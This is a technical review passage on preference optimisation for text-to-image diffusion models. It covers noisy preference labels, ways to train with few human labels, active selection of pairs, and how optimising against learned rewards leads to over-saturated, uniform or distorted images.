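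The formula implies the opposite. The maximum loss is 2 at $\alpha=0.5$ but 20 at $\alpha=0.05$, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss plus a small bounded term. A label to which the generator gives only a 5% chance pushes on the margin with a force of 0.95 under ordinary DPO, 0.33 at $\alpha=0.5$, and 0.81 at $\alpha=0.05$, the value the schedule would choose with $\mu=1$. Unless the formula contains an error, the schedule leaves suspect labels with most of their influence, and something else must explain the method's good results.

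Those results are consistent across most of the scores. With 20% of labels flipped, *α-DPO* reports an ImageReward score of 1.00 for SDXL, compared with 0.91 for ordinary DPO and 0.72 before tuning. The corrected loss again did badly, scoring 0.85, and so did cDPO, scoring 0.86. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes cDPO as turning hard labels into soft ones according to the noise rate. Training on the original labels narrowed the gap between α-DPO and the corrected loss, with α-DPO scoring 1.05, the corrected loss 1.03, and ordinary DPO 0.97. With 40% of labels flipped, images from the α-DPO generator still had higher HPSv2 scores than images from the untuned generator 70.6% of the time, while most rival methods fell below 50%.

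*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also traces Diffusion-DPO to the forward KL divergence. Its method, DMPO, uses the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the generator produces images that are unlikely under the target distribution. The resulting loss is bounded, and a label has almost no influence on training once it conflicts strongly with the generator. DMPO should therefore limit the damage from wrong labels, as α-DPO aims to, although the paper presents it mainly as a way to match people's strongest preferences more precisely.

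### Training on each quality separately

Jang and colleagues keep the pairs that Semi-DPO relabels and tell the generator where the conflict lies. Their method, MCDPO, attaches five results to each pair, showing whether the recorded winner won, lost or tied on the human label, PickScore, the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and CLIP. The generator receives these results as extra text during training. Its target is

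$$P(x^w\succ x^l\mid c,\gamma)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i\,\big(r_i(c,x^w)-r_i(c,x^l)\big)\Big)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for quality $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\gamma_i$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If the loser is more beautiful, $\gamma_i$ reverses the sign for beauty, so the pair no longer teaches the generator to make uglier pictures. Each pair also appears a second time with the images and results swapped. To make a new picture, the user asks for a win on all five.

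Training can improve easy qualities at the expense of harder ones, so it randomly replaces some of the scoring models' results with ties. Without this step, the tuned SD1.5's images beat the original model's 96.0% of the time on the aesthetic score, but only 49.2% of the time on CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt. With this step, the win rates were 91.8% and 57.6%.

Jang and colleagues compared several ways of training SD1.5 on 18% of Pick-a-Pic. They measured win rates against the original generator, averaged over six automatic scores. Diffusion-DPO won 66.7% with randomly chosen pairs, 78.7% with conflict-free pairs and 59.0% with conflicting pairs alone, so it improved on the original generator even in the last case. MCDPO won 81.1% with random pairs and 77.0% with conflicting pairs alone. Choosing conflict-free pairs therefore gave Diffusion-DPO most of MCDPO's advantage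 without any change to the loss.

On pairs where the person and the aesthetic predictor chose different images, the generator trained with ordinary DPO agreed with the predictor only 35% of the time. It therefore agreed with the person about 65% of the time, as it was trained to do. This is a simpler explanation than the one Jang and colleagues give, which is that training damaged the generator's sense of beauty. The predictor may also be a poor guide to what Pick-a-Pic users find beautiful.

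### Scoring with models trained on similar labels

Most of these results are measured with reward models, and some methods use the same models to choose their training labels. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case. It relabels each pair by a majority vote of scoring models, including HPS, CLIP, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor, and reports win rates on those scores. On Pick-a-Pic prompts it won 85.2% of comparisons by HPS score, 14.5 points more than Diffusion-DPO. This shows that a generator trained on a scorer's choices gets higher scores from that scorer, which would be true even if people liked the images less.

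In a similar experiment, Zhang and colleagues relabelled Pick-a-Pic by majority vote among the original human label, PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and an aesthetic predictor, then trained SD1.5 on the new labels with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Its ImageReward score rose from 0.16 to 0.32, well over half of the improvement Adaptive-DPO achieved.

The overlap between the filtering and scoring models explains only part of Semi-DPO's gain. Semi-DPO also scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on MPS, which is not one of the five filtering models (13.5 versus 12.7). When the researchers added the filtering models one at a time, PickScore raised the ImageReward score by 0.06, while ImageReward itself raised it by 0.03. However, reward models trained on similar human choices can share biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models.

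Adaptive-DPO avoids direct overlap because it trains without a reward model, but the indirect problem remains. A reward model fitted to many people's labels mostly reflects what the majority prefers. Giving minority labels less weight moves the generator towards the majority's preferences, so its score from such a model should rise whether the minority made mistakes or had different taste.

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that the scores can be misleading. When they trained SD1.5 to imitate only the winning images, it scored 0.31 on ImageReward, almost twice as much as Diffusion-DPO, but they judged its images to be of low quality.

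Semi-DPO's results are less impressive on tests that check the content of a picture. GenEval checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. SD1.5 scored 47.3 on it with Semi-DPO, up from 43.0 with Diffusion-DPO, but SDXL's score rose only from 58.0 to 58.4. On T2I-CompBench++, another test of this kind, SDXL did better with Semi-DPO on counting and complex prompts but worse on colour, shape and texture.

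Human evaluations are scarcer. Jang and colleagues had people rank images that five versions of SD1.5 generated for 100 prompts. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 3.70 for the original generator, 3.28 for Diffusion-DPO and 2.14 for MCDPO. MCDPO came first 46.5% of the time, and the next highest share was 13.1%. This is the best evidence that any of these remedies produces images people prefer, though Jang and colleagues do not say how many people took part. They also left out the version trained on conflict-free pairs, so the ranking does not show whether people would notice any benefit from the new loss over simply filtering out conflicting pairs.

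Li, Xu and colleagues report that DMPO matched or beat existing methods in human evaluations and on automatic scores. *α-DPO* includes one human study, but its evidence comes mainly from reward models.

### Mistakes, minority taste and newer generators

None of these methods can distinguish a mistaken label from one that reflects an unusual taste. Adaptive-DPO would reduce the weight of the minority label on the cat-girl pair if the generator came to favour the other picture, and Semi-DPO would ignore the label if any of the five models ranked the other picture higher. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they aim to find the label "more consistent with general public".

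Down-weighting labels that look noisy could suppress a substantial amount of real taste. In *Personalize at Test Time*, personal weights predicted Pick-a-Pic users' choices better than shared weights did, so at least some of the apparent noise in the pooled data is predictable from who made the choice. Pick-a-Pic's user identifiers would make it simple to check how the down-weighted labels are distributed across users. If they were spread evenly, carelessness would be a plausible cause, but if they belonged mostly to certain users who chose consistently, the method would be suppressing those users' taste. A stricter test would ask those users to judge the tuned generator's images.

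Suppressing minority labels could also reduce the variety of images. *α-DPO* is designed to favour the most common preferences, but its experiments do not measure how much variety is lost. Li, Xu and colleagues claim that DMPO increases diversity, although its reverse KL divergence also favours the most common preferences.

The published tests of Adaptive-DPO, Semi-DPO, α-DPO and MCDPO all use SD1.5 and SDXL, which are much older than current generators. According to *Linear-DPO* (2026), DPO research on images has largely overlooked flow matching, the method behind many newer systems. The closest evidence comes from *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026), which tested preference training on newer generators but did not flip any labels. Ordinary DPO raised the GenEval score only from 0.68 to 0.69 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 0.65 to 0.66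 on FLUX. CaPO, which Jang and colleagues list among the methods that avoid conflicts by preferring images that are better on every quality, reached 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. If DPO changes newer generators this little, wrong labels may do them less harm, but cleaning the labels would also help less.

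## Training with few human labels

Diffusion-DPO usually uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has about 851,000 human labels. Several groups have tried to get similar results with a few thousand new labels or none. Their methods need far less new annotation, but most still rely on human judgments collected earlier for another purpose.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* corrects a large set of synthetic labels with a small set of human ones. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) uses only synthetic labels. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pairs photographs with damaged copies of them, while Xian and colleagues pair correct captions with altered ones. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho) uses the generator's own prediction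 error as the reward. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) still relies on a person's feedback, but collects it while the generator is training.

| Approach | New human labels | Other training signal | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* | 1,250 pairs | 3,750 pairs labelled by Qwen2.5-VL | DPO on 1,250 or 5,000 human labels |
| Wu, Huang and Wei | None | 1.2 million labels from GPT-4 Vision | Training on human datasets |
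| Chen and colleagues | None | 512 photographs with damaged copies | Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human labels |
| Xian and colleagues | None | A million captioned images, with altered captions | Imitating the same images |
| Kim and Cho | None | The generator's error in predicting noise | The untuned generator |
| Hiranaka and colleagues | 512 or 1,152 images judged per prompt | None | An earlier method with 5,000 judgments |

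### Correcting synthetic labels with human ones

If a developer can pay people to label only a quarter of the image pairs, a vision-language model can label the rest. But training on both kinds of label as if they were equally good also teaches the generator the labelling model's biases. Qwen2.5-VL, the main labeller in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, agreed with people on about 83% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of the HPD v2 pairs. Its errors were systematic. It often gave too little weight to words such as "8k" and "hyper-detailed", and it put less weight on photographic realism than people did.

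The proposed method, DeDPO, trains on the synthetic label for every pair. On the pairs that also have a human label, it subtracts the loss for the synthetic label and adds the loss for the human one:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\mathcal{L}(u,g) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\mathcal{L}(u,z)-\mathcal{L}(u,g)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}(u,b) = -b\log u-(1-b)\log(1-u)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of pairs and $n$ is the number with human labels. For each pair, $u$ is the generator's implied probability that the first image wins, $g$ is the synthetic label and $z$ is the human label. A label of 1 favours the first image and 0 favours the second. $\mathcal{L}$ is the Diffusion-DPO loss in a form that also accepts labels between 0 and 1.

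If the developer chooses the human-labelled pairs at random, the average synthetic loss on them equals, in expectation, the average over all pairs. The two synthetic terms then cancel, leaving the expected loss on human labels, however inaccurate the synthetic labels are.

The three terms also combine into one target for each pair. A pair without a human label keeps the target $g$, and a pair with one gets

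$$w = g+\frac{N}{n}\,(z-g)$$

Suppose the synthetic label is 0.3, the human label is 1 and people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, chosen at random. The target is then $0.3 + 4\times0.7 = 3.1$. The pair had a three-in-four chance of getting no human label, in which case the target would have been 0.3. The average over these two outcomes is $\tfrac14\times3.1+\tfrac34\times0.3 = 1$, which equals the human label. If the person had chosen the other image, the human label would have been 0, the target −0.9 and the average 0.

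No probability can equal 3.1, so training on this pair alone would widen the margin indefinitely, and other pairs have to limit it. In the experiments, half of every batch had human labels, which reduces the factor from 4 to 2 and the target from 3.1 to 1.7. The average of 1.7 and 0.3 is again 1.

The table gives the average PickScore for images from SD1.5 and SDXL after training on 5,000 pairs or a part of them.

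| Labels | SD1.5, Pick-a-Pic | SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | SD1.5, HPD v2 | SDXL, HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 synthetic, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| The same mixture with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.71 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

With a quarter of the human labels, DeDPO matches or nearly matches training on all of them. On HPD v2, though, this is an easy standard to meet, because quadrupling the human labels did not improve SD1.5's PickScore and improved SDXL's only slightly.

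The correction cannot make 1,250 human labels as informative as 5,000. For a simple average, such as how often people choose the brighter image, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 1,860 human labels if Qwen agrees with people on 83% of pairs, or about 2,640 if it agrees on 93%. These figures use the experiments' weighting and assume that people and Qwen each choose the brighter image about half the time. The near-tie with 5,000 labels therefore probably occurs because more labels improve the scores only slightly.

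Bad synthetic labels can also do harm. When random flips left only half of the synthetic labels correct, DeDPO scored 21.65 on SD1.5, better than the uncorrected mixture (21.56) but worse than ignoring the synthetic labels (21.76). The correction removes the bias from the loss on average, but estimating that bias from a small sample adds noise.

The labeller must also be independent of the human labels. If the generator itself learns from the 1,250 human labels and then labels all the pairs, it will reproduce most of those labels. The correction is then based on the few errors in the human-labelled pairs, although errors remain in the others. In the experiment with self-training, DeDPO raised the score only from 21.79 to 21.84.

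The benefit was smaller in human ratings than in the automatic scores. About 20 raters judged roughly 800 pairs of images for each comparison. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO's images to those from the uncorrected mixture 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% of the time for visual quality. They preferred images from the generator trained with 5,000 human labels over DeDPO's images 54.0% of the time. The raters did not compare DeDPO with training on the 1,250 human labels alone, so their judgments do not show whether the synthetic labels helped.

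The experiments also relied on more human labels than the stated budget. Each training pool contained only the 5,000 pairs ranked highest by PickScore, which had learned from hundreds of thousands of human choices in Pick-a-Pic. In a check with 5,000 random Pick-a-Pic pairs, SD1.5 scored 21.67 with 1,250 human labels, 21.69 with the uncorrected mixture, and 21.75 with either DeDPO or full human labelling. DeDPO still works without PickScore filtering, but its gain over the human labels alone falls from 0.15 to 0.08.

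### Using a vision-language model as the annotator

Wu, Huang and Wei built VisionPrefer, a dataset that contains no human choices. For each prompt, GPT-4 Vision rated four images from 1 to 5 on match to the prompt, beauty, fidelity and harmlessness. Fidelity means that objects have the right shape, so a hand should have five fingers. Ranking the images by the average of their four ratings yields about 1.2 million pairwise labels for 179,000 prompts.

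Wu, Huang and Wei report that the labelling took about 15 days, with two accounts each making 10,000 requests a day. That allows for 300,000 requests, but rating the images for 179,000 prompts on four qualities separately would need 716,000, or about 36 days. Either duration is shorter than the two months that ImageReward's annotators spent on 136,892 pairs.

To test the labels, the team trained a reward model, VP-Score, with the same network as ImageReward. It scored the image that people preferred higher in 66.3% of ImageReward's test pairs, 79.4% of HPD v2's and 67.1% of Pick-a-Pic's. These results were 1.2, 5.4 and 6.0 points better than ImageReward's, but HPSv2 still did better on HPD v2 and PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, the datasets they were trained on.

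VP-Score's lead over ImageReward suggests that a developer without a budget for annotators can do about as well with many synthetic labels as with a much smaller human dataset. It doesn't mean that a synthetic label is worth more than a human one, because VisionPrefer has nearly nine times as many labels as ImageReward's dataset and about twenty times as many prompts, and three of its four generators also supplied images for Pick-a-Pic.

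GPT-4 Vision's choices matched human labels about 70% of the time. Wu, Huang and Wei argue that this makes it a suitable annotator, because two people agree about as often. But a model that misses a certain fault will probably miss it throughout 1.2 million labels, whereas different people's mistakes partly cancel out.

The fidelity ratings hint at such a fault. GPT-4 Vision gave most images the top score, which the instructions reserve for images with no errors, and Wu, Huang and Wei conclude that most of the images have no substantial distortion. But Pick-a-Pic's images come from similar generators, and Liang and colleagues' annotators found only about 10% of them free of such flaws. The instructions differed, but such a large gap suggests that GPT-4 Vision missed many flaws that a careful person would mark.

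The question format also affects models and people differently. GPT-4 Vision matched human labels more often when it scored each image than when it ranked the images directly. But the painting specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study agreed with one another more when they compared paintings than when they rated them.

Later models are better judges but still have weaknesses. GPT-5, for example, did little better than chance at choosing a correct but unusual image over a typical but wrong one. Its labels would therefore not help much in teaching a generator to draw the unusual scenes some prompts request.

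People liked images from generators trained on VisionPrefer about as much as images from generators trained on human datasets. Three annotators ranked images from versions of SD1.5 trained directly on different sets of labels. On ordinary users' prompts, the VisionPrefer version beat untuned SD1.5 in 59.0% of comparisons, the Pick-a-Pic version in 59.4% and the HPD version in 57.1%. With about 470 comparisons each, these figures have margins of error of more than 4 points. Before the annotators saw the images, reward models chose the best three of 64 for each prompt, so the result depends on selection as well as training.

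A clear advantage of a synthetic annotator is that the developer can change its instructions and relabel everything. When SD1.5 was tuned with VP-Score, a safety filter flagged 4.4% of the images it made from unsafe prompts. The filter flagged 20.2% when VP-Score's training data left out the harmlessness ratings, close to the rates for HPSv2 (21.1%) and PickScore (22.3%).

This process relies on human judgment before the labelling begins. Wu, Huang and Wei defined beauty and fidelity, gave all four qualities equal weight, and used human preference labels to compare GPT-4 Vision with two other models. These few researchers decided in advance how much beauty matters compared with accuracy, which in an ordinary dataset depends on thousands of separate choices.

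### Photographs and their damaged copies

If both images in a pair have faults, a preference label identifies only the less bad one. Chen and colleagues therefore used professional photographs as the winners and altered copies of them as the losers. They took 25,096 photographs from HPDv3 and kept those with above-average colourfulness. To make each loser, software found the most eye-catching part of the photograph, and an old inpainting model redrew it, usually less well.

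SD1.5 or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5 Medium) first learns to favour the photographs over its own images, which brings its output closer to them. It then trains on the pairs with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The baseline is Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic's 851,000 pairs.

| Generator and training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, untuned | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 |
| SD1.5, 851,000 human labels | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 |
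| SD1.5, 512 photograph pairs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 |
| SD3.5 Medium, untuned | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 |
| SD3.5 Medium, 851,000 human labels | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 |
| SD3.5 Medium, 512 photograph pairs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 |

The gains are largest on HPSv3, which was trained on the same dataset that supplied the photographs and may give high scores to pictures that look like photographs. The gains over human labels are much smaller on the other two scores.

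Most of the improvement comes from the first stage, imitating the photographs. On SD1.5, that stage alone raised HPSv3 by 0.85, the pairs alone by 0.13, and both together by 1.35. Scores barely changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the damaged copies used as losing images with new images that SD1.5 had made from the photographs' captions.

The 512 pairs also reflect much earlier human judgment. Photographers took the pictures, and HPDv3's builders had already filtered them for beauty. Chen and colleagues then used PickScore to remove pairs whose two images had similar scores and to select the 512 highest-scoring photographs. Without the colour filter and both PickScore steps, SD1.5's gain on ImageReward fell from 0.22 to 0.06, well below the 0.17 from human labels. Its gain on HPSv3 was still 0.93, slightly more than from human labels. Chen and colleagues say their method does not depend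 critically on curation, but the HPSv3 result supports this much better than the ImageReward result does.

The winning images can also be AI-generated. The same two-stage training did better on all the preference scores when it used popular images from Civitai, a site where people share AI-generated images. SD1.5 reached 0.74 on ImageReward and 8.67 on HPSv3. Visitors' reactions determined which images counted as popular, so these pairs also depend on human preferences, but nobody had to hire annotators.

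Training on photographs may correct a fault in the usual preference labels. Chen and colleagues found that training SD1.5 on preference pairs often made images smoother or changed their texture without making them more realistic overall. On SD3.5 Medium, training against a learned reward with Flow-GRPO raised preference scores but made the images more uniform in style. A further round of training on photograph pairs made colours and lighting more natural in their examples.

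The age of Pick-a-Pic's images may be part of the problem. Training SD3.5 Medium on the dataset's labels with Diffusion-DPO lowered its score on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, from 4.09 to 3.96, whereas training on photographs raised it to 4.26.

Chen and colleagues tested whether tuning with photographs harms a model's anime and concept art. Eighteen people compared images for 15 prompts in each style. By majority vote, the tuned SD3.5 Medium beat the untuned version on 11 prompts in each style. It beat Diffusion-DPO on 9 anime prompts and 10 concept-art prompts, which could easily be chance. The photographs did no obvious harm to these styles, but 15 prompts per style is a small test.

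### Right and wrong captions

A developer can also keep the image and change the words. Xian and colleagues have a language model alter the caption of an image so that it no longer fits, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". The correct caption $c^w$ is the winner and the altered one $c^l$ is the loser. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,w(t)\,\big[\Delta(c^w)-\Delta(c^l)\big]\Big)$$

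$$\Delta(c)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

where $w(t)$ weights the different noise levels. This is the Diffusion-DPO loss with two captions for one image instead of two images for one prompt. It falls when the generator becomes better at removing noise from the image with the correct caption than with the wrong one. As in Diffusion-DPO, the loss can also fall if the generator simply gets worse on the losing side. Image quality did decline after several steps of training, so Xian and colleagues limited the size of the term for the wrong caption.

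They first trained SD1.5 to imitate a million captioned images from a synthetic dataset built around DALL·E 3, a stronger generator. After this step alone, the model beat untuned SD1.5 on 76.0% of the HPSv2 prompts, as scored by ImageReward. Adding the caption pairs raised this win rate to 82.3%. When scored by CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, the win rate rose from 52.0% to 56.0%. Much of the improvement on ImageReward therefore came from imitating a stronger generator.

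Xian and colleagues also trained on Pick-a-Pic, and describe their results there as "comparable performance without using any human annotation". However, they trained on only the winning image from each pair, and identifying the winner still requires a human label.

Wrong captions can help a generator learn to put the cat inside the box, but they don't show which of two correct pictures of the cat is more attractive. That information has to come from the choice of images, and Xian and colleagues start from a collection they consider high-quality. Some caption edits may not help with accuracy either. Leaving out changes to spatial relations improved several scores for one version of the method, perhaps because words such as "left" are ambiguous when a caption doesn't specify the viewpoint.

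### The generator's own confidence

Kim and Cho do without labels, chosen images and an outside reward model during training. Their method, SOLACE, has SD3.5 Medium make 16 images for a prompt. It then adds known noise to each finished image and measures how accurately the generator can predict that noise. The reward is

$$R = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\log\big(\text{MSE}_t+\delta\big)$$

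where $\text{MSE}_t$ is the mean squared error at noise level $t$, averaged over eight samples of noise, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of noise levels, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Halving the error at every level adds about 0.69 to the reward. Flow-GRPO then makes the images with above-average rewards more likely.

The idea is that pretraining has taught the generator what real images look like and how they relate to captions, so it should separate an image from added noise more easily when the image looks real and matches the prompt. Kim and Cho report clear gains in placing and counting objects, writing legible text and matching the prompt. On these measures, SD3.5 Medium came close to SD3.5 Large, which has more than three times as many parameters. Scores from human preference models improved only modestly.

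This pattern makes sense because an image can be easy to predict without being attractive, and blank images are the extreme case. When Kim and Cho trained on every denoising step, the generator learned to make blank or textureless pictures, in which added noise is trivial to detect. They prevented this by training only on the last 60% of the steps. Someone had to look at the pictures and decide they were bad, so designing the method still required human judgments, though very few.

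SOLACE may also favour conventional pictures, since a generator should predict noise best in images like those it has seen most often, so an unusual picture that some people love could get a low reward. Using SOLACE alongside human preferences seems more promising than using it instead of them. When Kim and Cho applied SOLACE to generators that had already been trained on outside rewards, the generators' images matched the prompts better and scored only slightly lower on the original reward.

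### Asking better questions during training

Most labels in a fixed dataset are for images that the generator being tuned would never make. Hiranaka and colleagues instead collect human judgments on the generator's current output. In each round, Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes 64 or 128 images for one prompt, and a person marks the good ones and picks the best of them.

A good-or-bad mark is a crude reward, because it treats a barely acceptable image and an excellent one alike. HERO turns the marks into a continuous score. It trains a small network $E$ that represents each image as a list of numbers, so that good images end up closer to the best one than bad images do. With $S$ for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, the loss for a good and a bad image is

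$$\max\big(0,\; S(\text{best},\text{bad})-S(\text{best},\text{good})+0.5\big)$$

The published formula has the two similarities the other way round, which would push good images away from the best one, so it presumably contains a misprint. The reward for any image $x$ in the batch is then

$$R(x)=S\big(E(x),E(x_{\text{best}})\big)$$

and DDPO uses it to update the generator. The next round does not start from completely fresh noise. Half of the new images start close to the noise that produced the best image, and the rest start close to the noise behind one of the good images.

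Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO with D3PO, an earlier method that also uses human judgments during training. For the prompt "1 hand", untuned SD1.5 drew a normal hand 11.9% of the time. HERO raised this to 34.2% with 1,152 judgments, while D3PO had reached 33.3% with about 5,000. The D3PO figure comes from its original paper, so different people may have judged which hands were normal.

Four other prompts used 512 judgments each. The share of successful images rose from 35.4% to 80.7% for a single blue rose in a vase, and from 42.2% to 75.0% for a black cat sitting inside a box. For mountains seen from a train window, it rose from 41.2% to 99.5%, but having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt reached 93.8% with no human feedback. DreamBooth, which trains on a few example images, reached 92.2% with four images that the evaluators had chosen. Collecting hundreds of judgments is worth considering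 only after methods that need little or no human feedback have failed.

The continuous reward seems to extract more from each judgment. On a prompt about a narcissus and its reflection, HERO succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 78% when every good image earned 1 and every bad image earned 0. Rewarding similarity to the average good image instead of the best one gave 82%. The evaluator provides the extra information by choosing one favourite, which takes little additional time.

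The success rates partly reflect the choice of starting noise. HERO also uses the saved noise to make its final images, so a user who started from ordinary random noise might see a smaller improvement. The evaluators who trained each version also judged its success, which is reasonable if the aim is to satisfy one person but gives little evidence of what others would think.

HERO needs few labels for a single prompt, but collecting 512 judgments for every prompt in Pick-a-Pic's second version would total about 30 million judgments. Some of what a generator learns from one prompt does carry over to others. One evaluator preferred green mountains and another snowy ones, and both preferences reappeared in images for a related prompt about a hiker. Training on one prompt to reduce nudity raised the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%. No one has yet tested how far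 a few hundred judgments can improve a generator across thousands of unrelated prompts.

Developers can also need fewer labels if they choose which pairs of images to show people, an approach known as active selection. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label gives about a reward gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first image wins. This product is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0475 for a pair in which one image has a 95% chance of winning, so a label on the evenly matched pair is about five times as informative.

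A reward model may predict an even split between two images because it has not learned enough about images like them, in which case a human label helps. It may also have correctly learned that people are divided, in which case another label adds little. Training several reward models separately can help distinguish these cases. If one model gives the first image a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%, a human label is evidence against one of them. If they all predict an even split, people probably are divided.

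Active selection would favour many of the pairs removed by the PickScore filters in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* and in Chen and colleagues' work. Pairs with a clear preference are safer when each label has a strong effect on the generator, but the generator learns less from them about close choices.

It also breaks DeDPO's assumption that every pair is equally likely to get a human label. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* proves that the correction still works with unequal chances, as long as the developer knows them and replaces $N/n$ with one divided by each pair's chance. If disputed pairs have a 50% chance of a human label and the rest have 10%, the factors are 2 and 10. For a synthetic label of 0.3 and a human label of 1, the targets become 1.7 and 7.3. A few labels on apparently easy pairs would have a large influence, which makes training less stable. But the developer cannot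 reduce the easy pairs' chance to zero, because any bias that the synthetic labeller shows only on those pairs would go uncorrected.

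## What happens when a generator is optimised against a learned reward

Policy optimisation makes high-scoring images more common, including those the reward model overrates. Even if these overrated images are rare at first, they can come to dominate the output. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting generator's images has garish colours that people dislike, but the reward model scores these images one point higher than the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training multiplies their odds by about 22,000, which raises their share of the output from 0.1% to 96%.

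Testing the reward model beforehand would barely reveal the mistake. Among 10,000 test pairs from the same generator, only about 20 would include a garish image, so getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The training set would also contain few labels for such images, so a handful of misclicks, or one user with unusual taste, could have caused the error.

A reward model that has learned from a random misclick will repeat the mistake whenever it scores a similar image. More labels would reduce such errors, but generating more images during policy optimisation gives the generator more chances to find them rather than averaging them out.

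### Rising rewards and falling quality

Reward over-optimisation, which many papers call "reward hacking", appeared with the early methods too. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 against CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore. When they pushed the optimisation too far, the images looked worse and matched their prompts less well. Even without training, the images that BLIP-2 scored highest got worse as the number of candidates grew from 16 to 64 to 256.

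Later methods raise the reward further. Xue and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using HPS v2.1, a later version of the HPSv2 reward model. The average reward rose from 0.239 to 0.297 with DDPO, 0.357 with ReFL and 0.365 with DanceGRPO.

The table compares each run's training reward with a separate score. None of the runs used a KL penalty. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, and the last two come from Xue and colleagues.

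| Generator | Training reward | Change in reward | Separate score | Change in separate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium | GenEval's object checks | 0.63 to 0.95 | DeQA | 4.07 to 2.77 |
| SD3.5 Medium | Accuracy of lettering | 0.59 to 0.93 | DeQA | 4.07 to 3.66 |
| SD3.5 Medium | PickScore | 21.72 to 23.41 | DeQA | 4.07 to 4.16 |
| FLUX.1 dev | HPS v2.1 | 0.304 to 0.372 | GenEval | 0.659 to 0.561 |
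| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS v2.1 | 0.239 to 0.365 | GenEval | 0.421 to 0.521 |

Training on HPS v2.1 made FLUX.1 dev worse at following prompts but made Stable Diffusion 1.4 better at it. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the older model, made many basic mistakes, so images that looked better probably also tended to be more accurate. FLUX.1 dev was already fairly accurate, so it had more accuracy to lose. Over-optimisation therefore depends on the generator as well as the reward.

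The PickScore run kept its image quality but lost variety. Liu and colleagues looked at the images and report that they converged on a single style and that different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. Metrics such as DeQA and PickScore are computed on one picture at a time, so a generator that makes the same good picture repeatedly can still score well.

Over-saturation is another common failure. In *Pref-GRPO*, FLUX.1 dev's scores kept rising as it trained on HPSv2, but its images became severely over-saturated at around step 160. Training the same generator on UnifiedReward, a reward model built on a vision-language model, made its images unnaturally dark. Xue and colleagues describe images from training on HPS v2.1 alone as "oily".

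Other learned scores can miss these faults, so a developer who monitors training only with preference models may not notice them. The HPSv2-trained version of FLUX.1 dev beat the original on PickScore (22.62 against 22.42), ImageReward (1.34 against 1.27) and an aesthetic predictor (6.20 against 6.13). But its score on UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images meet specific requirements in the prompt, fell from 61.3 to 58.8.

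*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps. The generator, Janus-Pro, builds an image piece by piece rather than by diffusion. With HPS as the reward, HPS and aesthetic scores rose while the images matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. With an object detector as the reward, the detector's score rose while preference and quality scores fell.

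Every reward that Hong and colleagues tried also led to distorted objects, duplicated limbs or merged bodies, including a person with a bear's head. To see why training did not prevent this, they collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, in which only one image had such a fault. HPS gave the image without the fault the higher score in 53% of pairs, about the same as guessing. ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half, and the aesthetic predictor in 42%.

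Training on HPS raised Janus-Pro's realism score on WISE, an automatic test, from 0.36 to 0.45, even though Hong and colleagues saw faults in the tuned images. Either the untuned images were even less realistic, or the test misses many of those faults. Having people rate images at regular intervals during training would settle such questions, but these experiments rely mainly on automatic scores and the researchers' own inspection.

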